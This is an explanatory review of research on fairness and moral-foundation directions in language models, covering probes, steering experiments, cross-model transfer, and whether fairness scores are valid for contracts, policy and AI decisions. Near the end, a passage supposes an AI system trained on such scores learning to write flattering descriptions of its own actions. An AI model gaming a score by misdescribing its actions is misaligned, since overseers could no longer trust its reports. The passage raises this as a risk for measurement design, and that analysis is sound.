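Changing the examples had a larger effect. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published scenarios, five for each foundation. The new fairness direction had a cosine of 0.14 with the one from the original sentences. By comparison, the original sentences' directions for different foundations had an average cosine of about 0.41 with each other, using the same method at a nearby layer. The original fairness direction therefore seems to have been more similar to the original care or loyalty directions than to the new fairness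 direction.

Psychologists would expect the opposite result from valid measures, because two measures of one concept should agree more closely than measures of different concepts. Five scenarios are too few to estimate a direction precisely, so noise must account for some of the disagreement. Even so, the result is a reason not to call a direction from one set of sentences the model's fairness direction.

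### What the foundations have in common

The average cosine between the probes for the six foundations was 0.26 at layer 7. To see whether this was unusual, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between these was 0.013, which means they were nearly at right angles. The moral foundations therefore share something that the other six concepts don't.

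A simple model shows what this means for a composite. If every pair of foundations had a cosine of exactly 0.26, we could write each direction as

0.51 × shared component + 0.86 × specific component

where all the components have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The shared component then accounts for 26 per cent of each direction's squared length. As with the pairs in FairVec, adding the directions strengthens whatever they share, so the shared component would account for 68 per cent of the sum of all six. A composite can thus consist mostly of what its parts have in common, even if each part is mostly distinct.

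The shared component could still be emotional charge rather than anything moral. The sentiment probe doesn't rule this out, because it is only one of the six comparison probes, and the near-zero average shows how little that probe has in common with those for tense or number. A better control would use six kinds of emotional but non-moral sentences, on subjects such as illness, storms or winning a prize, each with neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a control of this kind but did not run it.

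The comparison concepts are also less closely related to each other than the moral ones are. Care, fairness and loyalty are all moral concerns, while tense and topic don't belong to any obvious family. Directions for six sports or six illnesses might also have positive cosines with each other, so the difference between 0.26 and 0.013 is good evidence of a common component but weaker evidence that the component is moral.

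The choice of neutral sentences can create a common component too. When Reblitz-Richardson used one shared set of neutral sentences for six non-moral concepts, the average cosine between the concepts' directions rose to 0.53, because the same neutral average was subtracted from each. Anyone building several factor directions can avoid this by matching each concept with its own neutral sentences.

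### Are moral dilemmas sums of their parts?

Reblitz-Richardson tested composition most directly with dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one example, a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. The six foundations form 15 pairs, and each pair had 20 dilemmas, again with neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson used a probe to find a direction for each pair's dilemmas, then projected it onto the span of the two foundations' directions to measure how much of it they explained.

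Unrelated pairs of foundations serve as the baseline, to allow for what all the moral directions have in common. These are the average results:

| | Relevant pair | Unrelated pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, best layer for each dilemma | 11.8% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2 1B, average over all layers | 9.1% | 3.9% | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B, best layer for each dilemma | 9.0% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

The relevant foundations explain more than the unrelated ones. In the smaller model, the difference at the best layers is 7.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 10.0). Choosing the best layer for each dilemma exaggerates the shares explained, so the average over all layers is the safer figure. The difference in that average is 5.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 6.9).

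The foundation directions leave between 88 and 91 per cent of each dilemma direction unexplained. Using all six foundations instead of two raises the average share explained only from 9.1 to 10.9 per cent, so the other four account for little of the rest. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the unexplained part represents the conflict itself, such as the need to trade one concern off against another.

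Writing style is another likely contributor. The dilemmas are short stories, while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to the dilemmas, the directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90 per cent of pairs, but the cut-offs often failed, so the change of style must have shifted the hidden states.

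Errors in the estimated directions would also lower the share. Suppose every estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the errors are unrelated. The measured share would then be only about 40 to 45 per cent, even if a dilemma's true direction were exactly the sum of two foundations. The observed 9 to 12 per cent is well below this, so errors alone are unlikely to explain the remainder. But because errors lower the measured share, the result does not show that a dilemma's direction is 12 per cent composition and 88 per cent something new.

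The two foundations in a dilemma usually contributed about equally. The exception was the conflict between fairness and sanctity, where fairness accounted for only about a third of the explained part. The calculation assigns any shared contribution to the foundation entered first, so if fairness was entered first, its own contribution was even smaller.

### Testing the parts of fairness itself

In the dilemma experiment, fairness is one part of a composite, the dilemma. Fairness is also one part of the sum in a method by Hu and colleagues, which adds vectors for the five foundations and gives more weight to those whose vices a probe detects in the text. Both studies treat fairness as one unit, so they can't show whether it consists of equality and proportionality, or of responsibility, benefit, joy and reward. But the dilemma results show that a model's direction for a complex moral subject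 can overlap with the directions for its parts, and that the overlap may be small.

Researchers could use the same method to test fairness directly. They would first build a fair–unfair direction from crossed examples, in which fair outcomes are pleasant as often as unfair ones. From other texts, they would build separate directions for equality, proportionality and impartial procedure, each running from cases that satisfy the principle to cases that violate it. They would then measure how much of the fair–unfair direction these three explain, and compare that share with the share explained by three directions for another moral concept, such as loyalty to family, friends and country. All the texts should have the same style, so that a difference between stories and statements can't lower the share.

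They would also need more examples. If a direction estimated from 32 pairs has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, and errors shrink as they do for simple averages, 320 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.97. A concept that was exactly the sum of two parts would then have a measured share of about 90 per cent, instead of 40 to 45. A measured share of 10 per cent would therefore be much stronger evidence against the proposed parts than it is with today's small samples.

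The share is worth calculating separately for different kinds of dispute. Proportionality might explain much of the direction for pay disputes, such as the one over the £9,000 bonus, and impartial procedure might explain more of it for trials and exams. If so, the model would have no single set of weights for fairness, and a fixed composite would fit some disputes better than others.

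## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A model may not use a fairness direction when it judges fairness, even if the direction is estimated precisely. Researchers test this by steering the model, which means changing its hidden states along the direction while it runs, and checking whether its answers change.

### How steering works

The usual intervention adds a multiple of the direction to a hidden state:

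h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The later layers use h′ instead of h.

Suppose the later layers computed the verdict by taking the dot product of the hidden state with some vector j. Steering would then change the verdict by α(v · j). If v and j were at right angles, the verdict wouldn't change, even if v separated fair from unfair texts perfectly. Real layers are more complicated, but this is a reasonable approximation when α is small.

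A convincing test needs several things:

- It needs several strengths, both positive and negative. The answers should move steadily one way as α rises, which gives a dose–response curve.
- It needs random directions of the same length, since any push disturbs a model. The later layers probably hardly respond to most random directions, so a harder control is to shuffle the labels of the example texts and compute a direction from the shuffled groups.
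- It needs a pleasant–unpleasant direction of the same length, in case the fairness direction only pushes the model towards approval.
- It needs questions worded both ways, such as "Was this fair?" and "Was this unfair?" A direction that just makes "yes" more likely would raise the "yes" answers to both.
- It needs a check on general ability, because a push strong enough to damage the model may change its moral judgements too.

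Adding a vector shows that the later layers respond to it, but perhaps only at strengths that ordinary texts never produce. To test whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, one can remove it instead:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This sets the hidden state's position along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. (Setting the position to its average over many texts may be safer, because zero can be an unusual value.)

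### Steering a moral questionnaire

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along directions that contrast scenarios about one moral foundation with scenarios about social norms. They then had each model rate the items in the questionnaire by Atari and colleagues from 1 to 5. The score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so it can register shifts too small to change the model's most likely rating.

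The same α can be a large push in one model and a small one in another. The researchers therefore expressed the strength as a fraction, ρ, of the average length of the hidden states at that layer. They tried seven values of ρ from −0.2 to 0.2.

In the instruction-trained Llama with eight billion parameters, the fairness score rose by 0.191 points for each unit of α. The slope was 0.239 for care, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Measured against ρ, the model's slope was 1.42, which appears to be an average over the foundations. At that slope, the strongest push would move a score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale, which is a small effect.

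The responses were close to straight lines, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring involves no random sampling and almost any direction would therefore give a nearly straight line for small pushes. The researchers also tried every layer and chose the one with the largest positive slope among those with a good fit. A random direction should have a positive slope at about half the layers, so it would almost certainly pass somewhere in a 32-layer model. This makes it unsurprising that 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation passed.

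The size of the slopes could be more informative, but the study reports no steering with random or pleasantness directions for comparison. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for moral stance had larger effects than random directions, though the effects were still modest.

The check on general ability is more reassuring. Yu and colleagues gave 11 of the models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. No model's accuracy fell by more than 2.25 percentage points at the strengths used for the questionnaire. The eight-billion-parameter Llama lost at most 0.6 points at those strengths but 2.85 points at twice the maximum.

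The fairness score is the average of the questionnaire's equality and proportionality scores. It could rise if only one of them rose, or even if one rose more than the other fell. Reporting the two slopes separately would show which idea of fairness the vector promotes, without requiring new experiments.

### Ten features against one direction

Yu and colleagues also steered with the sum of the ten sparse-autoencoder features they had picked out for each foundation. They scaled the features to the same length before adding them, then scaled the sum to length 1. Steering with the sum had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation.

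Steering with the sum of the parts had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction, but this may be partly because the sum disturbs the model more. In the instruction-trained Llama, the sum reduced MMLU accuracy by about 3.4 points at the highest steering strength, compared with 0.6 for the whole direction. A fairer test would compare the two at strengths that reduce general ability equally. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), summarising earlier work, concludes that steering with sparse features has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

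The result also shows that the size of a steering effect doesn't measure how well a vector represents a concept. The researchers chose the features for their similarity to the whole direction, yet the sum of those features usually outperformed the direction itself.

### Why fairness can steer well and read badly

In the same Llama model, fairness had the second-largest slope, although at some layers the fairness direction gave Reddit posts about fairness lower scores than posts without moral content. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the model's answers about fairness depend only on the first, and the fairness direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that posts about fairness are 1 higher than other posts on the first number and 1 lower on the second, perhaps because of their style. These posts then score 0.2 lower on the fairness direction, even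 though adding the direction to a hidden state raises the number that the answers depend on.

The projection then scores fairness posts 0.2 lower, since 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. But adding the direction still raises the first number by 0.6, so it changes the answers as intended. Irrelevant differences between posts can therefore make the projection misleading without changing the effect of adding the direction.

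The steering layer may also differ from the layers where the reversals occurred, because the researchers chose it by the size of the slope. A less favourable explanation is that the fairness vector raises ratings in general. The slopes cover only the foundation that matches each vector, so they can't rule this out. A table of all 25 slopes (five vectors by five scores) would show whether the fairness vector affects the fairness score more than the care or loyalty scores.

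### What a shift in questionnaire answers shows

The fairness vector in this study represents the topic of fairness, not whether conduct is fair, so adding it may only make fairness more prominent in the model's processing. That would raise ratings for statements about fairness, but the higher ratings wouldn't show that the model had become better at telling fair from unfair conduct.

The questionnaire also measures agreement with principles. A model that agrees more strongly that people should share rewards equally might still approve of a manager who divides a £9,000 bonus by work done. Testing this would require steering the model while it judges cases.

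Yu and colleagues also tried other questionnaires, using a vector from authority to care. On a questionnaire about human values, the slopes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent). This overstates the evidence somewhat, because two of the six outcomes are broader scores that overlap with the other four. On a questionnaire about political views, only 4 of 14 models moved as predicted. They didn't run these tests with a fairness vector.

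A model's judgements may not predict its actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests this by asking a model which option someone else should choose, then having it make the same decision itself. It counts a gap when the model consistently recommends an acceptable option but usually chooses one that violates a norm. The model can reason before giving its judgement but has to act immediately, so part of any gap may come from having less opportunity to think. A steering study could use both measures to test whether a fairness direction changes the model's choices as well as its recommendations.

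### Readable before instruction training, used after it

*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides the clearest example of a distinction that can be decoded from a model but doesn't affect its answers. The study used 100 dilemmas, half from the manga *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, to compare Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction training. It described each event in three ways: one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning and one abstract.

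They then asked the model whether the actions were justified and measured the gap between its logits for "Yes" and "No". Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

| | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe at telling sympathetic from condemning versions, best layer | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Average change in the Yes–No gap from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
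| Cosine between the framing direction and the Yes–No direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A change of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 195,000. Before instruction training, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.09 to 0.16, so any effect was tiny. The cosine in the last row corresponds to v · j in the formula above.

The researchers also tested the instruction-trained model by replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 20 for one version of a dilemma with the hidden state for the other version. This recovered 89 per cent of the gap when they swapped one way and 52 per cent the other way. They then made four framing directions perpendicular to the Yes–No direction and removed them, which shrank the gap by 82 per cent. Removing any of 20 random sets of four directions shrank it by at most 23 per cent.

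Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction training changed how the model uses the information about framing, not whether the information exists. The evidence is strong for the instruction-trained model but weaker for the base model. A base model continues text and may not treat the prompt as a question, so it could have ignored the question rather than the framing. *Principled Under Pressure* guards against this by requiring a base model to give the answer options at least half of the total probability.

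Their finding may not apply to every model. The sympathetic version raised the Yes–No gap in all ten instruction-trained models they tested, but they compared only Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction training. In the study by Yu and colleagues, steering also changed the answers of base models. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 with instruction training in the smaller Llama, but the Qwen base models were about two to four times as steerable as their instruction-trained versions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* also found that the effects of moral content fell by 13 to 48 per cent after instruction training in four small models and changed inconsistently in three larger ones.

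Konrad and colleagues also checked whether their framing direction just captured pleasantness. They wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the direction from these pairs had a cosine of 0.02 with the Yes–No direction, compared with 0.31 for the moral framing direction, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the result at that layer.

The moral framing direction also aligned with other evaluative contrasts, including good–bad, true–false and correct–incorrect. Its average peak alignment was 0.16 for these contrasts and 0.04 for neutral ones such as cat–dog. A fairness direction could likewise affect judgments of every kind, so a test should include questions about truth and quality as well as fairness.

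### When one direction isn't enough

*Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study of Gemma 3 4B with 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, tried to change the verdict by steering along a single direction, the average framing direction. This recovered less than 5 per cent of the judgement gap, far less than swapping the whole hidden state did in the later study. A model can therefore use a distinction that one direction barely captures, and a failed steering experiment doesn't show that the model doesn't use fairness.

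A successful steering experiment can also mislead, because the effect may not be specific to fairness. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied six moral systems in 13 models and found that each system had its own direction, but that the directions could partly substitute for one another when the researchers intervened. Steering along a fairness direction might therefore work only because it pushes the model towards moral approval, which a care direction could also do.

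Researchers can find directions with more separate roles. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) crossed two features of moral texts, the style of reasoning and the verdict, so that each style occurred with each verdict. In three models, the resulting directions correlated with their own feature at more than 0.85 and with the other at less than 0.06. Steering along the reasoning-style direction had an effect of more than one standard deviation, and a further test ruled out a general tendency to accept as the explanation. To do the same for a fairness direction, researchers would cross fairness with pleasantness.

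### Moving a direction to another model

A researcher who finds a fairness direction in a small open model can't use it in another model by simply copying the numbers, because each model arranges its hidden states differently. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* by running the same texts through both models. They then find the table of numbers T that brings hₛT, the transformed hidden states of the source model, as close as possible to the hidden states of the target model. A direction v in the source model becomes vT in the target.

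The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the target models' own vectors across 11 concepts. This is less surprising in the tests where T was fitted on the same texts as the direction. If there are fewer of those texts than numbers in a hidden state, T can usually reproduce the target's hidden states for them exactly, so a transferred difference of means would be identical to the one computed in the target model. Huang and colleagues also fitted T on texts about unrelated concepts, which is a much better test, and report that the vectors still transferred.

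Their results for "fairness" concern gender bias, not fairness in the everyday sense. They measured how often the models' outputs used words such as "women" and "female", and treated a lower percentage as fairer:

| Model being steered | No steering | Own vector | Vectors from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 98% | 56% | 64%, 54% |
| Qwen2 | 44% | 50% | 42%, 38% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 36% | 52%, 54% |

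Qwen2's own vector made its result slightly worse. All the percentages are even, which would fit a test on 50 outputs, so the rise from 44 to 50 per cent may reflect a change in only three outputs. The measure also counts a text as fairer if it doesn't mention women.

A linear map T from one model to another should transfer a composite fairness direction as the sum of its transferred factors, because (v₁ + v₂)T = v₁T + v₂T. But T may change the factors' weights by stretching one more than another. Rescaling each factor in the target model before adding them would restore the chosen weights.

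### How reliable steering is

Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* identifies two predictors of success that researchers can calculate in advance. One is how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agree in direction. The other is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the average difference. If the fairness differences point one way in disputes about merit and another way in disputes about procedure, their average may steer the model poorly in both.

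The same study found that different prompt wordings gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's only fairness direction, or even the best one.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss side effects. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered models while they wrote summaries. Stronger steering gave more control over the text but made the summaries less coherent and less faithful to their sources. Steering for toxicity also changed the summaries' sentiment, and a fairness vector that contains pleasantness would probably have a similar side effect.

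Adding several vectors creates further problems. The longest vector counts most in a plain sum, and *ORBIT* (2026) found that which vector is longest changes from layer to layer. Directions that overlap, such as casual and empathetic (cosine 0.46), can reinforce each other too much, while opposed ones, such as concise and expert (−0.45), partly cancel. According to *SYNC* (2026), earlier attempts to merge vectors had mixed results, and adding each vector at a different layer worked better.

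*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reached the more optimistic conclusion that adding vectors works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. But its main examples were language and conciseness, which are largely unrelated, whereas the proposed factors of fairness overlap heavily.

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) offers a way to handle such overlap. The method controls utilitarian and duty-based reasoning together by making the smallest change to the hidden state that moves it to the chosen position along each direction.

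A sum of moral directions can still be useful. When Hu and colleagues steered Llama with a weighted sum of five foundation vectors, it gave fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals. For each foundation, a probe estimates the probability of the corresponding vice. The foundation's weight is zero unless that probability exceeds a threshold, and it increases the further the probability is above the threshold.

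### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared steering along a sum of fairness factors with steering along one learned fairness direction. The experiment with ten sparse features comes close, but Yu and colleagues chose the features by their similarity to the learned direction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) addresses a closely related question about personality. It extracts a direction for two traits together, then tests whether a combination of the traits' separate directions can explain the joint direction.

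A fairness experiment could start with a fair–unfair direction L, learned from crossed examples, and a composite C, the sum of separate directions for equality, proportionality and impartial procedure. The researchers would then split L into two parts:

L = P + R

P is the projection of L onto the span of the factors, and R is the remainder. The researchers would steer with L, C, P and R at the same layer, along with pleasantness and random directions as controls. C and the controls should have the same length as L, while P and R keep their own lengths. If the model's response is roughly linear, the effects of P and R should add up to the effect of L.

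This would test which part of L the model responds to, which the angles between directions can't show. Suppose L has length 1, P has length 0.6 and R has length 0.8, so the factors explain 36 per cent of L. If L shifts the fairness verdict by 1.0, P by 0.9 and R by 0.1, the model responds mostly to P, the part that the factors explain, even though P is shorter than R.

For each case, the model would answer whether the outcome was fair, unfair and pleasant. The possible results would have different meanings:

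| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| L, C and P shift the fairness verdict by similar amounts, and R does little | The factors cover most of what the model uses, and equal weights are adequate |
| L and P work, but C doesn't | The factors are useful, but their weights are wrong |
| L and R work, but C and P don't | The model uses something missing from the list |
| C works, but so does the pleasantness direction, and both also change the answers about pleasantness | The composite may work through pleasantness |
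| Random directions do as well as L and C | The experiment provides no evidence for either direction |
| None of the directions works | The model may ignore fairness here, or one direction may not be enough |

In the last case, the researchers could swap whole hidden states between fair and unfair versions of a story, as Konrad and colleagues did with framing. If this changed the verdict, the model would be using a difference between the two versions that none of the steering directions had captured.

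The £9,000 bonus would be a good check on the individual factors. Pushing the model towards equality should make it rate £3,000 each as fairer and dividing the money by work done as less fair. Pushing it towards proportionality should do the reverse. If either direction raises the fairness ratings of both divisions, it is producing general approval and shouldn't be included in the sum.

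## Deciding what a fairness score may be used for

A fairness score that has passed every test so far could still be unsuitable for a particular use, because each use draws a different conclusion from the score and each conclusion needs its own evidence. Izzidien proposed using his measure to assess contracts and policy documents and to give AI systems a sense of fair action. The following year, Izzidien and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that they had not set out to produce a fully validated tool for documents.

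### Contracts, policies and AI systems

Izzidien suggested that a fairness score could help to judge contracts under EU and UK consumer law. In the UK, a contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. Using the score this way means inferring such an imbalance from a clause's low score. But a clause such as "We may change our prices, and your subscription will continue" contains no unpleasant words, and its fairness depends partly on whether another clause lets the customer cancel. Scoring each sentence separately would not account for that other clause.

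This use needs predictive validity, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) defines as how well a measure predicts things that are related to the concept but didn't go into the measure. A better test would compare the scores of several hundred clauses with court rulings on them. High accuracy on more sentences about shopkeepers and murderers would not be enough.

A flag from the composite is also less likely to be right when unfair clauses are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 clauses are unfair, and the composite is as accurate on these 1,000 clauses as it was with USE on the 200 test sentences. It would flag 45 of the unfair clauses and about 257 of the fair ones, so only 15 per cent of the flagged clauses would be unfair. With SBERT's accuracy, about half would be unfair. The SBERT result might be good enough to decide which clauses a lawyer reads first, but not to reject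 clauses automatically, and real contracts are surely harder than the test sentences.

A later paper on legal documents, *Using the interest theory of rights and Hohfeldian taxonomy* (2023), treats rights and duties as the most important features for software to capture. Rights and duties are much closer to the legal definition of an unfair term than joy or reward are.

For policy documents, Izzidien suggested tracking how changes in wording relate to a policy's results. But a low fairness score may reflect only the policy's subject. "Employers who withhold wages must pay a fine" would probably score low because of "withhold" and "fine", although the rule protects workers. Governments often change a policy's funding when they change its wording, so researchers would need comparable places that kept the old wording to show that the new wording caused better results.

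Izzidien also argued that relying on people to work out everyone's rights and responsibilities creates a bottleneck, and that AI systems should be able to do this themselves. A system would then treat a high score for an action's description as permission to take the action. This is the most demanding use, and it needs evidence that the scores match careful human judgements of the actions the system considers, including rare ones, and that the descriptions leave out nothing important.

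Fitz hoped, more modestly, that mapping a model's embeddings would help AI safety researchers examine models from the inside instead of relying on the models' answers, as brain scans help researchers study people. Such a map can't replace behavioural tests, because a model may not use what it encodes.

Someone could also skip embeddings and ask a language model directly whether a clause is fair, but using its answer would require the same evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's types of validity to examine language models as judges.

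### The argument from a pro-social bias

Izzidien had a general reason to expect his measure to work. He argued that texts contain a bias in favour of acts that help other people, just as they contain gender bias, and that this pro-social bias is universal. The argument has four steps:

1. People everywhere dislike being harmed and like being helped.
2. They therefore praise helpful acts and condemn harmful ones, and their language records this.
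3. Embeddings preserve the record, because words for harmful acts occur near words such as "irresponsible" and "punished".
4. Closeness to words such as "responsible" and "beneficial" therefore measures fairness in any culture.

War and cruelty are the obvious objection to the idea that people favour helpful acts. Izzidien replied that even a ruthless ruler wouldn't want others to treat him as he treats them. This is a good defence of the claim that people dislike being harmed, but a weaker one of the claim about language, because people also write about harm done to others, and some celebrate it when they write about conquests.

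He and his colleagues also limited the claim to texts that represent ordinary life, which excludes fantasy and science fiction, where eating elderly people might be normal. But ordinary human writing also includes war propaganda. If builders may leave out any text that praises harm, the pro-social bias will come partly from their selection.

The best-supported claim is that embeddings preserve moral evaluations. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, found moral directions in one family of models trained without moral labels. But embeddings could preserve moral distinctions without keeping fairness separate from other kinds of goodness.

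The final step is the weakest, since many disputes about fairness arise because one person's gain is another's loss. A shared dislike of harm may produce agreement about someone who kicks a baby, but when two workers want the same bonus, their shared preference doesn't settle which of them should get it.

Izzidien considered cultural differences, such as hosts in one country welcoming guests with a large hot meal while hosts in another offer only a cup of tea. He argued that one rule covers both, because nobody wants less than they are due. That is plausible, but the word "due" already contains the idea of fairness that the rule is supposed to explain.

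### Disagreement about luck and merit

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) tested how more than 65,000 people in 60 countries divide money when interests conflict. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, two workers did a job, and one received six dollars while the other received nothing. A third person could leave the division alone, split the money equally or give the second worker less than half.

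Some participants learned that luck had decided who got the money, and others learned that the better performer had received it. For a third group, redistribution cost money, and an equal split removed two of the six dollars.

Across the world, people accepted inequality more readily when it came from performance than from luck. The cost of redistribution affected their views much less. People in different countries disagreed mainly about inequality from luck. Norwegians usually shared money that one worker had received by luck, while people in China did so much less often. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck.

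In a follow-up in Norway and China, adults could redistribute rewards between two children. Chinese adults accepted luck-based inequality between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while acceptance in Norway was close to zero.

These results are a serious problem for a universal score. In any one model, "One worker won six dollars in a draw and the other got nothing" has a single score. Most Norwegians would apparently want it on the unfair side, and many people in China would not. No choice of weights can satisfy both. (Some participants may have left the money alone because they didn't want to interfere, so the experiment may exaggerate the disagreement about fairness.)

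Opinions also differ within countries. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country, meaning they are more inclined to accept inequality that comes from performance but not inequality that comes from luck. A score fitted to a national average could therefore match the views of some income groups better than others.

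### Three possible targets

A fairness score could be an attempt to measure any of three things:

| Target | Evidence that the score is right | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| How texts use words such as "fair" | It matches the contexts in which writers use them | Studying how newspapers discuss pay |
| What most people in a group judge fair | It matches ratings from a representative sample of the group | Predicting which decisions staff will object to |
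| What is fair | Good arguments support its verdicts | Deciding whether a contract term should stand |

Izzidien thought that his method might work on texts from other periods. If it were applied to embeddings of nineteenth-century books and recorded common opinion accurately, it might score denying women the vote as fair. Historians could learn from that score, but it would be no reason to think that the exclusion was fair.

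In *The Talent Paradox*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2026) found that Americans accept inequality from talent more than inequality from luck, even after allowing for their beliefs about how much control people have over each. If gains from luck are undeserved because people don't control them, the same should apply to gains from talent. People may have another good reason for the distinction, or they may be inconsistent. A fairness score that matched majority opinion would reproduce this distinction without showing which explanation is right.

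Izzidien wrote that he was not inferring a moral course of action from people's pro-social tendencies. This answers the objection that facts about what people prefer can't establish what they ought to do. But ruling on a contract or guiding an AI system requires a conclusion about what is fair. He also wrote that his method could help explain what makes things "intrinsically fair".

Anyone who bases a decision on opinions about fairness has to defend a further premise, that those opinions should settle the matter. It seems reasonable for an employer to share out holiday dates in whatever way most of the staff consider fair, but the same premise would be a poor basis for a criminal trial. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many technical debates about fairness are really about values, and that expressing them in mathematics makes them harder for the people affected to follow. Anyone using a fairness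 score to make a decision should therefore state the premise in ordinary language, separately from the formula.

### Would the person wish it for themselves?

The golden-rule test is meant to correct for texts that praise racist violence by checking whether the attackers would accept the same treatment. In *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, Izzidien and Stillwell (2021) run this test with ALBERT, a language model that predicts missing words. To assess a sentence about a man murdering a security officer, they give ALBERT "a man would ___ like to be murdered". ALBERT fills the gap with "not", so the murder counts as unfair.

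The researchers acknowledge that their method can score deserved punishment as unfair. To test "The police arrested the hacker", they have ALBERT fill the blank in "A hacker would ___ wish to be arrested". It supplies "never", so a justified arrest counts as unfair. Their solution is to test the crime instead of the arrest. ALBERT completes "A hacker is ___ happy being hacked" with "never", with probability 0.44. They reason that hackers have to accept being arrested because they object to being hacked themselves.

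This solution has limits. Izzidien noted that a driver who accepts his speeding ticket as fair would still object to a beheading, which he wouldn't wish on himself. The corrected test covers only the offence, so it would give the same result for a fine and a beheading.

A deeper problem is that a guilty thief could argue that the judge should let him go, since the judge wouldn't want to go to prison either. Izzidien and Stillwell give two replies from earlier philosophers. The first is that if the thief were the judge, he wouldn't want anyone to ask him to break the law. The second is that the judge must also consider the rest of society, which doesn't want criminals to go free.

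Both replies are convincing for an ordinary theft. But a judge who enforces an unjust law would also prefer not to break it, and an angry public may want an innocent person in prison. The replies therefore depend on the law being just and the defendant being guilty, and the golden rule alone can't establish either. Nor can the software. It has to get the crime from a word such as "thief", so it would treat a wrongly convicted person as guilty if the text used that word, and it would have no crime to test in "The judge sentenced the defendant".

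The philosopher Richard Rorty imagined an even harder case, a consistent Nazi who would favour his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Izzidien and Stillwell reply that the discovery would change his views, and that such violence contradicts human dignity. The first reply is a prediction that could be wrong about a particular fanatic. The appeal to dignity is stronger, but it relies on a moral principle beyond the golden rule.

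The paper also gives very little evidence that the software works. It prints three golden-rule completions, all negative, and no accuracy figures. It doesn't show how ALBERT completes a sentence about a pleasant act, such as "A customer would ___ like to be thanked", so we can't tell whether the model responds to the act or usually fills the blank with a negative word.

### When a score becomes a target

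People change their behaviour when a score affects them. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as part of consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure, including those on society. Many US school districts rated teachers by changes in their students' test results and used the ratings in employment decisions. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers had a reason to teach to the test instead of offering a broader education.

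A company could likewise word its contracts to raise their fairness scores. Suppose it uses a language model to write 100 versions of a clause, all giving customers the same rights, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will typically be about 0.025, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the company used that version, the clause would count as fair without giving customers any more rights.

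Now suppose the versions also differ in how fairly they treat customers. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 and unrelated differences in wording have one of 0.10, fairness accounts for a fifth of the variance:

0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2

If both follow a bell curve, on average only a fifth of the gain from choosing the highest score will be a real gain in fairness. The same problem would arise if developers trained an AI system to choose actions whose descriptions score well. Training could reward flattering descriptions as much as fair actions, especially if the system wrote the descriptions itself. The descriptions should therefore come from another source, and people should check a random sample of high-scoring cases as well as low-scoring ones.

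A measure can also do harm even when nobody tries to manipulate it. Jacobs and Wallach describe US healthcare software that used patients' expected costs to represent their need for extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with similar needs. Only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected were Black.

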